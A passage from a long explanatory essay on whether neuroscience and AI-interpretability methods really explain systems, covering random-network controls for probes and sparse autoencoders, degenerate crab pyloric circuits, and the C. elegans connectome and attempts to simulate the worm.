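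So the study doesn't show that the same methods fail on brains. A method that relies on averaging over many similar cells, for example, might work better there. But most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of part instead of hundreds, it does the same thing every time, and researchers can record and change anything in it. If a method gives misleading results on the chip, its users need a reason to think it works better on a brain. Sensible-looking results aren't enough, because the results on the chip looked sensible too.

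Another objection is that Jonas and Kording could have run better experiments. They could have written a program that only added, and made their lesions while it ran. They say this would have made the lesions far more meaningful, and that knowing about adders in advance would have helped them search for one. They left it out because neuroscientists have no comparable way to make a brain do only one thing. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes describing each module of the chip and then using the wiring to combine the descriptions, which might produce an account that would satisfy an engineer. It adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules to describe.

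The study concludes that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". This does not prove that experiments can't explain a chip.

The games are also poor stand-ins for behaviour. Nobody played them, and the lesion test ended at the first frame. The three games have so much in common that 80% of the transistors whose loss stopped any game stopped all three. Jonas and Kording reply that laboratory behaviours also mix many processes, such as attention, vision and movement. Krakauer and colleagues think neuroscience should fix this. They want researchers to use careful behavioural experiments to break a behaviour into its component processes before looking for those processes in the brain. The chip study partly supports them, since its lesions were hard to interpret mainly because the "behaviour" was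 a whole game. But their approach requires tasks that separate the processes, and such tasks are hard to find.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Besides using the chip to test whether a method finds organisation that exists, researchers can test whether a method finds things that don't. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for the number of points it checked. If an analysis checks 1,000 points, and each has a 5% chance of passing by chance alone, we should expect about 50 false alarms.

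*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to artificial networks. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method still produces an explanation of how this network does a task, the explanation can't be about anything the network learned. Sutter and colleagues' perfect fits to untrained language models are an example.

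The paper turns this into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 1%.

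The experiments used probes, simple models trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far more often than guessing would. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes at the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those at the middle layers did better than probes in the random copies.

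The other layers may still contain the information. Even a random network usually turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "wonderful" and which with "dreadful". The probe's success is then evidence about the words and the probe's own training, but not about what BERT computes.

The trained network did outperform its random copies on a test of geography. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's word encodings, before any further processing, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers improved it slightly, and the difference was clear in the final layers. The model therefore does seem to add some geographic information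 to its word encodings, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

### Features found in random models

A popular tool for larger models is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a list of tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something people can recognise, such as legal language. Because there are so many features, researchers usually use another language model to describe each one from examples of text that activate it. They then score the description by testing whether a model can use it to identify where the feature is active.

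In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. As a control, the team gave each word a new random encoding every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method can detect when there is nothing consistent to describe.

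Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few words in every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature that is active only on the word "because" is easy to describe, so it can score highly even if the model has learned nothing about reasons.

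The result has exceptions. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smaller Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores distinguished trained models from random ones well. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because particular words and ideas are rare, while useful chess concepts may be common. They also concede that a random network performs a basic computation by preserving patterns in its input, and that the autoencoder may be describing this correctly. If so, the mistake is to treat the autoencoder's features as evidence of learning.

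### Planted features

Tests on random networks can't show whether a tool finds the right features when they exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of features to look for.

When all the features were equally common, one type, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200, although they reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation, so no one could have told from this measure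 that most of the features were wrong or missing.

Korznikov and colleagues then went back to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which one component kept its random starting values, or could move only a limited distance from them.

| Measure | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
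| Scores for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results count less against autoencoders than they seem to, because the partly random versions still learned a good deal. In one version, training could turn the direction that each feature adds to the activations by up to 37° from its random start, so more than a third of the direction's squared length could come from training. Still, the results show that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

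One reply to all these failures is that researchers just need better tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical safeguards that researchers have introduced one at a time and could apply routinely. It also describes the comparison with random networks as a weak test, because a method that passes may still fit several incompatible explanations.

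The paper's smallest example has one input and two units that both copy it, and the output is on if either unit is on. If we switch off either unit, nothing changes, because the other still copies the input, so a researcher who switches off one unit at a time might conclude that neither matters. If we force either unit on instead, the output is wrong whenever the input is off. Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on, so switching them off might have identified different transistors as necessary for Donkey Kong. It is easy to see that we should try both kinds of lesion in the two-unit network, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the backup routes.

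## How different circuits in the crab produce the same rhythm

Among crabs or lobsters of the same species, circuits with very different internal settings produce almost the same rhythm. Biologists call this *degeneracy*. An explanation of one animal's circuit may therefore not work for another's, whereas an explanation of one MOS 6502 chip works for all of them because they have the same wiring. Finding several explanations of one XOR network is a different problem because it involves only one system.

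The circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the muscles of the stomach. Neuroscientists know the ganglion unusually well, partly because its cells are large and researchers can find the same ones in every animal. Most of the cells are motor neurons, so their signals to the muscles are the circuit's output. The ganglion also keeps producing a rhythm in a dish after researchers remove it from the animal.

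That rhythm, the pyloric rhythm, has three beats. A neuron called AB fires bursts of spikes on its own, and two PD neurons electrically joined to it fire along with it. These three inhibit a neuron called LP and a group of five to eight neurons called PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds with a burst, then the PY neurons do, and the cycle begins again. In lobsters, each cycle takes about a second and a half.

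So we can explain the order of the beats in a few sentences, which nobody can yet do for the 432-parameter network's answers. But the explanation gives no numerical values for the synapses and cells, and neuroscientists often assumed that the circuit needs particular values to work.

### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this assumption by simulating the circuit with many values. They simplified it to three model neurons, one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY, with seven synapses between them. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage. They also used five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY. This gives 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths and 150 combinations of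 neurons, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of the circuits (20%) produced the three beats in the right order. To set a stricter standard, the team took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if each feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

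The passing circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, from no connection to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9% of the passing circuits, as it is in real animals.

This standard accepted cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds long, which may still have been too loose. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches respectively, and most of the synapses still varied in strength over the whole range.

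The team had chosen model neurons that behaved like real ones, so the 2.2% is not the chance that a random circuit would work. All five AB/PD versions, for example, already fired bursts at close to the normal rate. But the wide variation doesn't seem peculiar to this model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used a different kind of model and required the beats to start and end in one fixed order. Seven of the model's 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

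### Do real animals differ this much?

A model can show that different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but not that animals have those circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and simulations to question this inference from models to animals.

A neuron's membrane contains several types of ion channel, which are pores that let particular charged atoms through. A conductance is how easily current flows through all the channels of one type. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same neuron in each of 22 crabs. The highest value of each conductance was three to four times the lowest. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, puts the usual range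 at two- to sixfold.

This range is much narrower than the one in the models, but it doesn't seem to be due to measurement error. Each crab has two PD neurons, and *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* compares how strongly they express the gene for one type of channel. The levels differed three- to fourfold between animals but matched closely within each animal. Random error would have made the two neurons in each animal differ as well.

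In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) measured several properties of cells and synapses within the same crabs and compared them with the rhythm. Each burst started and ended at a similar point in the cycle from crab to crab. The most variable of these events, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 5% of a cycle.

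*Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* examines the neurons that control a leech's heartbeat. It argues that the strengths of the synapses largely determine the circuit's timing, so the neurons' own conductances need not differ between animals.

### Why the average circuit can fail

Researchers who build a model of a neuron often measure each conductance in several animals and use the averages. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. They simulated 2,000 neurons with random conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. But when they gave a model neuron the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

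| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

The sodium current produces a spike and this potassium current resets the cell afterwards, so a second spike needs enough of both. Neuron A has too little potassium conductance, C has too little sodium conductance, and B has too little of both. But averaging A and C gives conductances of 225 and 60, neither of which is low. One of the simulated neurons had almost the same values (229 and 60.2) and fired more than one spike per burst, though its other conductances also differed.

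On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space inside the corner. Averaging is safe when the average lies among the working neurons, as it did for the neurons that fired several spikes per burst. Researchers can't tell whether it does if they measure sodium in some cells and potassium in others. They would see that both conductances tend to be low, but not that at least one must be low in each one-spike neuron.

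Measuring everything in the same animal is better, but it may not be enough. The leech study recorded synaptic strengths and activity from the same individuals, but models built with those strengths still didn't reproduce the activity. This may be because the timing depends on the relative strengths of the synapses, so a small error in one can unbalance the whole model.

### What heat and chemicals reveal

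Circuits that look the same under normal conditions can behave differently under stress. Temperature is a severe test because it affects every protein in the circuit, and some much more than others. According to Marder, many biological processes become 1.5 to 4 times as fast with every 10°C rise. A 16°C rise would make the least sensitive of these about twice as fast and the most sensitive about nine times as fast, which could easily upset the timing between them.

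In nearly all crabs, the pyloric rhythm survives warming from 7°C to 23°C. It gets faster, but each part still takes up the same share of the cycle. Random searches through model neurons rarely find settings that tolerate heat so well, so the crabs' conductances can't be just any combination that works at one temperature.

At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal, as we would expect if the circuits differ inside. The breakdown doesn't by itself show which conductances are responsible. The animal's history also matters. Marder reports that circuits from crabs caught in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal at 11°C. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had gone silent, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a strong rhythm.

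After exposure to a high concentration of potassium, a circuit can look normal but still respond differently to another disturbance many hours later. The consistency between animals depends partly on chemicals from outside the circuit. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that the timing of the bursts varied more from crab to crab after researchers cut off the ganglion's supply of neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons behave. Adding some of them back typically reduced the variation.

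### Thousands of networks trained on the same tasks

Researchers can study degeneracy in artificial networks with no measurements missing. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks that neuroscientists often use. The tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a wave of a given frequency, and keep track of a position from speed and direction. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random weights until each reached the same low error.

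The team then measured how much the networks differed in three respects. For behaviour, they made the trials or the delay twice as long as in training and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, meaning how a network's activity changes over time, they fitted a matrix to each network that predicts its next state from its current one, and compared the matrices after rotating them into the best alignment. For weights, they used the distance

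*d*(*W*₁, *W*₂) = min over *P* of ‖*W*₁ − *P*ᵀ*W*₂*P*‖

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two networks' recurrent weights, and *P* renumbers the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

| What the team increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| How much training reshapes the network's internal activity | more alike | less alike | less alike |
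| Number of units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that favour sparse or simple weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

A harder task rules out more patterns of activity, which may be why the dynamics converge. It also moves the weights further from their random starting values, which Huang and colleagues think helps explain why the weights end up further apart.

Some of the difference in weights probably has no effect on the networks' answers. The units in these networks use a function for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Reversing the sign of a unit's constant and of all its connections to inputs, outputs and other units therefore doesn't change the network's answers. Renumbering the units doesn't correct for this, so the distance between two networks still includes these sign differences.

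When training changed the networks more, their dynamics on the original task became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became less alike. The result for errors is more worrying for anyone who studies a single network. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks had adapted too closely to their training trials. As with the crabs at 11°C, networks with similar activity under familiar conditions didn't necessarily behave alike under other conditions.

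### What do the working circuits have in common?

The circuits that Prinz and colleagues found produce the pyloric rhythm with different parameter values, so one might conclude that no list of such values defines the rhythm.

The values still matter, although this is a good argument against a single correct list. Nearly 98% of the model circuits failed to produce the rhythm, and a strong synapse from LP to PY almost always ruined it. Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. A complete list of values determines exactly what a model circuit does, but we can't work out the values from the rhythm alone.

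*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that different circuits can be expected to produce the same rhythm when they have many more parameters than the rhythm has features. Fewer circuits would qualify if they also had to reproduce the responses to heat and neuromodulators. There would probably still be more than one, because real crabs with different conductances all keep the rhythm over a wide range of temperatures.

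A relation among the parameters may describe these circuits better than a list of values. Nearly all the one-spike neurons have low sodium or low potassium conductance, although their individual values vary enormously. The pyloric circuit has a similar relation. The AB and PD neurons inhibit each follower neuron, LP and PY, through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the models that reproduced the rhythm, LP tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, while PY usually had a strong slow synapse, so LP recovered from inhibition first. Experiments on real animals point to the same arrangement.

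*Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* describes relations within single cells as well. In crab neurons, levels of the mRNA for ion channels varied up to fivefold, but certain pairs rose and fell together, and each type of neuron had its own set of pairs. These correlations could be how cells keep their activity stable, but they don't show on their own that the rhythm depends on them, since the same signal in the cell might control both genes in a pair. No one has found a short set of relations that picks out all 452,516 passing circuits and no others. Prinz and colleagues could see no obvious reason in the values why many of the other circuits failed.

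The other candidate is a shared pattern of activity. Crab circuits that produce the same rhythm share one almost by definition, because the rhythm is the activity of the motor neurons. The claim is more substantial for artificial networks, because their internal activity is separate from their output. The convergence on harder tasks supports it. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also found that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but only of a handful of types.

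Still, networks can share a pattern of activity that their task doesn't require. Ordinary networks often remember something by settling into a steady state or by drifting very slowly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity could be predicted from that of earlier ones. The new networks did the same tasks while their activity kept changing, and some performed better in difficult conditions they had not met in training. Ordinary training therefore partly explains why the usual pattern is common.

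For the crab, a relation seems the better answer, because it explains why the beats come in the right order instead of just describing them. It doesn't explain how the animal maintains the relation. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* notes that a neuron constantly replaces its ion channels, so the circuit must keep its rhythm while its parts change. Each cell might do this by regulating only its own activity, or the circuit might need feedback on the whole rhythm, perhaps from the muscles. Prinz and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2004 and left the question of how the circuit encodes its target to future work.

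## The roundworm, whose 302 neurons are fully mapped

The crab's stomach circuit has about 30 neurons and moves one set of muscles, whereas the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* control a whole animal that feeds, mates and flees. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring since 1986, and it has helped them explain several of its behaviours neuron by neuron. But they can't work out from the map alone how activity spreads through the nervous system, and nobody has built a simulation that reproduces the full range of a real worm's behaviour.

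### The map and its revisions

John White, who worked in the biologist Sydney Brenner's research group, produced the 1986 map. According to a 2025 essay on worm simulation in the magazine Asterisk, it was pieced together from five worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) reports that it also lacked many connections in the ventral cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled this gap by assuming, without good grounds, that the few neurons traced there were typical of the rest. The Transmitter's *New maps of neuronal connections reveal roundworms' wiring* describes revised maps of both sexes, male and hermaphrodite, which another team published in 2019.

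The hermaphrodite has about 7,000 synapses. Some are gap junctions, where current flows directly between two cells through a channel, and the rest are the usual chemical kind. More than 75% of the connections are the same from one worm to the next.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument that a genome is too short to list a brain's synapses doesn't apply to an animal as small as the roundworm. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which has 302 × 302 = 91,204 yes-or-no entries, far fewer than the roughly 100 million letters in its genome. If a wiring diagram alone could explain any nervous system, the roundworm's would be the most likely candidate.

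### What the map leaves out

The worm's wiring, unlike the MOS 6502's, isn't enough to simulate it, because several kinds of information are missing.

Biologists can't always tell from the wiring how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. Knowing which genes a cell uses doesn't always help either. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also sends a peptide signal. The 2019 maps include connection strengths, but these come from the anatomy of the contacts rather than measurements of their effect.

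Nobody knows how much weight a gap junction should have relative to a chemical synapse, so researchers have to choose a weighting. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) counts each gap junction as two chemical synapses, one in each direction, to draw the network as a single graph.

Researchers also lack much of the data they need on individual cells. In most worm neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes. To model one, a researcher would need to know how its membrane stores charge, how its shape affects the spread of current, and how these properties change as the worm learns. According to the Asterisk essay, for decades the only way to measure these properties was to attach electrodes to individual cells, which a person could do, with effort, for about three neurons at once.

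A neuron's role can also change while its wiring stays the same. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brain together with a range of behaviours. The relationship between some neurons' activity and behaviour changed with the animal's state.

Finally, neurons can communicate without touching, by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. In 2023, a team led by William Schafer and Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge published a map of this "wireless" network. The map is based on which cells make each peptide and which make its receptor, so it shows which cells could signal to which others, but not whether they do. On average, neurons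 have more of these links than synaptic ones. Schafer told Drug Target Review that the peptide network is much more decentralised than wired networks, which tend to have a few heavily connected hubs. In *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, a notice from the British research funding agency UKRI, he suggests that the two networks may process information differently.

### Comparing wiring with activity

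Neurons take in calcium when they are active, so biologists breed worms whose neurons contain a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. They can film most of the brain at once through a microscope. For years they had trouble matching each glowing dot to a neuron. In 2021, a team led by Eviatar Yemini solved this by colour-coding the cells, so researchers could compare recordings with the connectome.

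They found no correlation between how strongly two neurons were wired together and how closely their activity matched. An independent team replicated the result the following year. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) reports that some researchers couldn't believe the result, while others thought it natural, comparing it to the difference between hardware and software.

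The finding concerned only neurons that were active while the worm was left alone, and the activity of two neurons can rise and fall together without a synapse between them if a third drives both. Broader features of the wiring do seem to matter. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites experiments in which the map's hub neurons were strongly associated with correlations across the whole brain, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted those correlations. It describes the exact relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

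Randi and colleagues wanted to measure causes instead of correlations, so they stimulated neurons one at a time. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, held each worm still, and aimed a beam the size of a single cell at a new neuron every 30 seconds while filming the rest. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of head neurons, 66% of all possible pairs.

Only 1,310 pairs of neurons, about 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to pass than pairs without one, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons increased. The map therefore helped predict which pairs would respond, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed a separate test for *not* responding to each other.

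The team then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They took synapse strengths from the anatomy and signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but overall the simulation fit the measurements worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. The team also let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fit the measurements, without adding connections, and the agreement was still poor.

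Signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. Based on the anatomy, three types of neuron should not have responded to RID, but they responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

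Fifty-three pairs of neurons responded in normal worms but not in mutants, which makes them candidates for purely wireless signalling. Randi and colleagues think there are more, because their test misses pairs that use both wired and wireless signalling.

The atlas has weaknesses too. The genetic changes made the worms sluggish. After the experiment's drug treatment, they crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The responses also varied a lot, and the same stimulation didn't always produce one. Even so, the atlas predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than any anatomical model the team tried.

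### A model that needs the true wiring

In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, first posted in 2024 and revised in May 2026, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Andrew Leifer had also led the work on the atlas, and the new model used the atlas data. *Bridging the gap* describes a linear model with noise. In its simplest form, such a model is

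*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Wx*ₜ + noise

where *x*ₜ is the list of all the neurons' activities at time *t*, and *W* contains the strength of each neuron's effect on each other neuron. The team forced every entry of *W* to be zero unless the connectome has a synapse there. A computer then learned the remaining entries from the recordings.

The team tested the model by stimulating neurons in the simulation and comparing the results with data from worms the model had not used. The model predicted worms' responses 92% as well as other worms' responses did. It did much worse when the team shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections the same but putting them in the wrong places. Adding connections that the real worm lacks didn't improve the model.

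A model restricted to synapses can still predict responses between neurons that no synapse joins. Suppose neuron A excites B with a strength of 0.5, B excites C with a strength of 0.4, and A has no synapse with C. Raising A's activity by 1 raises B's by 0.5 one step later, and C's by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a step after that.

A neuron can also seem not to respond to another even when a synapse joins them directly. Suppose B inhibits C with a strength of −0.4, and A also has a direct synapse onto C with a strength of 0.2. After we stimulate A, C rises by 0.2 and then, one step later, falls to 0.2 below where it started. The atlas averages each response over 30 seconds, so the rise and fall would cancel out and C would seem not to respond to A.

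The two results therefore answer different questions and can both be true. In their main comparison, Randi and colleagues found that anatomy could not predict activity when it also had to supply the strengths and signs of the connections. Creamer and colleagues took the strengths from recordings and found that the wiring then helped a great deal. The 188 neurons in the head could form more than 35,000 connections, and the connectome shows which of them the model can ignore.

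This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths and still got poor agreement. The two models also make different assumptions about how activity changes over time, and Randi and colleagues warned that wrong assumptions in their model would add to the mismatch.

The 92% figure is also relative to how well responses in one group of worms correlate with responses in another. If that correlation were 0.5, the model's would be only 0.46, and much of what happens in a particular worm on a particular occasion would remain unpredicted. Worms could differ because of their internal states, their histories, or small differences in wiring.

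The model's success also does not show that wireless signals are unimportant, because a model with only synapses can imitate a wireless effect by giving large strengths to an indirect path. The shortest paths that could carry RID's effect to the three types of neuron take two or three steps and rely on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. The mutants are better evidence about that route than any fitted model. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may account for little of the total and still be very important for an individual connection.

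In a separate preprint, Leifer's group compared the overall organisation of the two networks. The clusters of neurons that are wired together mostly did not match the clusters that respond alike, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The best-connected neurons also mostly differed between the two networks. The geneticist Hannes Buelow, who took part in neither study, thinks the new model provides evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity, but says researchers can't see where in the model the causality comes from. He suggests testing the model on a part of the brain that biologists understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

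### Behaviours that biologists can explain

A light touch near a worm's head makes it back away, and a touch near its tail makes it move forward. In the 1980s, biologists traced the circuit behind these responses by following the wiring inward from the touch-sensitive cells and killing candidate neurons with a laser to see which response disappeared. Touch cells at the front activate the neurons AVD and AVA, which drive backward movement. Touch cells at the back activate PVC and AVB, which drive forward movement. The touch cells connect to the neurons for the appropriate direction partly through gap junctions and seem to inhibit those for the opposite direction through chemical synapses.

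This is a mechanistic explanation. Someone who knows it can predict, without calculating anything, what a worm with no AVD will do when touched on the head. The map was essential to finding this explanation because it narrowed the search to a few cells. But biologists also needed a simple behaviour to start from, and experiments to show which of the possible routes the worm uses.

Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same combination in a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study of smell. The team watched worms steer towards odours they like and away from ones they don't. A worm changes course by reversing, turning and then going forward again. According to the summary on SoylentNews, the worms timed their turns well and chose useful angles, rather than wandering until they happened to head the right way.

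The team followed ten neurons through this sequence and identified which of them detected the odour, planned the turn, started the reversal and carried out the turn. The activity of a neuron called SAA predicted the direction of the upcoming turn. The switch from one stage to the next depended on tyramine, a chemical that the neuron RIM releases after the reversal begins. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the navigation and the sequence of activity. A wiring diagram doesn't show this signal, so nobody could have worked out the full explanation from the map.

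Models of a few neurons have also done well. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control movement, with input from over 100 others. When its parameters are set using recordings, the model switches between forward crawling and reversal at seemingly random moments, as worms do.

### Simulating the whole worm

People had the idea of simulating the whole worm before most of the necessary data existed. The Asterisk essay traces the idea from a 1991 model of how the worm crawls, through two unsuccessful plans in the late 1990s, to a project at Hiroshima University in 2004. The simulated worm at Hiroshima reacted to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The researchers didn't know the electrical properties of the real connections, so they had a computer find values that made the simulated worm respond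 correctly.

In 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. He and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson then started OpenWorm, an open collaboration. Around the same time, David Dalrymple began Nemaload, a project at MIT to collect the missing data by stimulating neurons in living worms with light. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012. OpenWorm still exists but, according to the essay, has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the data aren't available.

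Smaller goals were easier to reach. *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) combined the full connectome with a standard model of a neuron. In the resulting model, stimulating PLM, the touch cells in the tail, started a steady rhythm of the kind associated with crawling. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013), Izquierdo and Beer searched the map for paths from the cells that taste salt to those that move the neck, and built models of how worms steer towards salt. They presented a set of models instead of one, which seems wise if different internal settings can produce the same behaviour, as they can in the crab.

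How well these simulations work depends on the standard used to judge them. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* starts from a model of all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses, and counts the model as performing a behaviour if most of the neurons known to accompany that behaviour become strongly active. The Asterisk essay proposes a much stricter standard, under which a good simulation should behave as a real worm would in the same surroundings, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift from the real worm's behaviour over time. No existing simulation meets this stricter standard.

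One essayist, who is working on such a simulation, thinks the tools now exist. Faster microscopes and better calcium indicators can show activity throughout the worm's brain. The essayist plans to record thousands of worms and use machine learning to infer the properties of every cell and synapse from the recordings.

In October 2025, the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, the latter a co-author of the microprocessor study, made a related proposal in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They argue that nobody can connect a cell's molecules to its activity because the existing gene maps, wiring maps and recordings come from different worms. They want researchers to record and stimulate the neurons of a living worm, then preserve the same worm and map its wiring and molecules, and repeat this in many worms. With enough of these matched sets, a computer model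 might learn how a cell's molecules determine its behaviour. Researchers would then test the model's predictions, for example by removing an ion channel from both the model and living worms.

This would remedy the shortage of measurements, but it may not add as much to understanding. One version of the plan is to measure how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, then connect the results like the units of an artificial network. If this succeeded completely, biologists would have a network of 302 units and know every number in it. ARC already has that knowledge of a network with only 16 units, and still can't explain its accuracy. The biologists would have some advantages over ARC, because they already know what many of the worm's neurons do and could run millions of experiments on a simulation that they could never run on worms, but they would still have to explain how the network works.

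### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

If researchers judge simulations by behaviour, they need to know how much realistic behaviour proves. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues tested this with a deliberately absurd model. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly and got the fly to walk.

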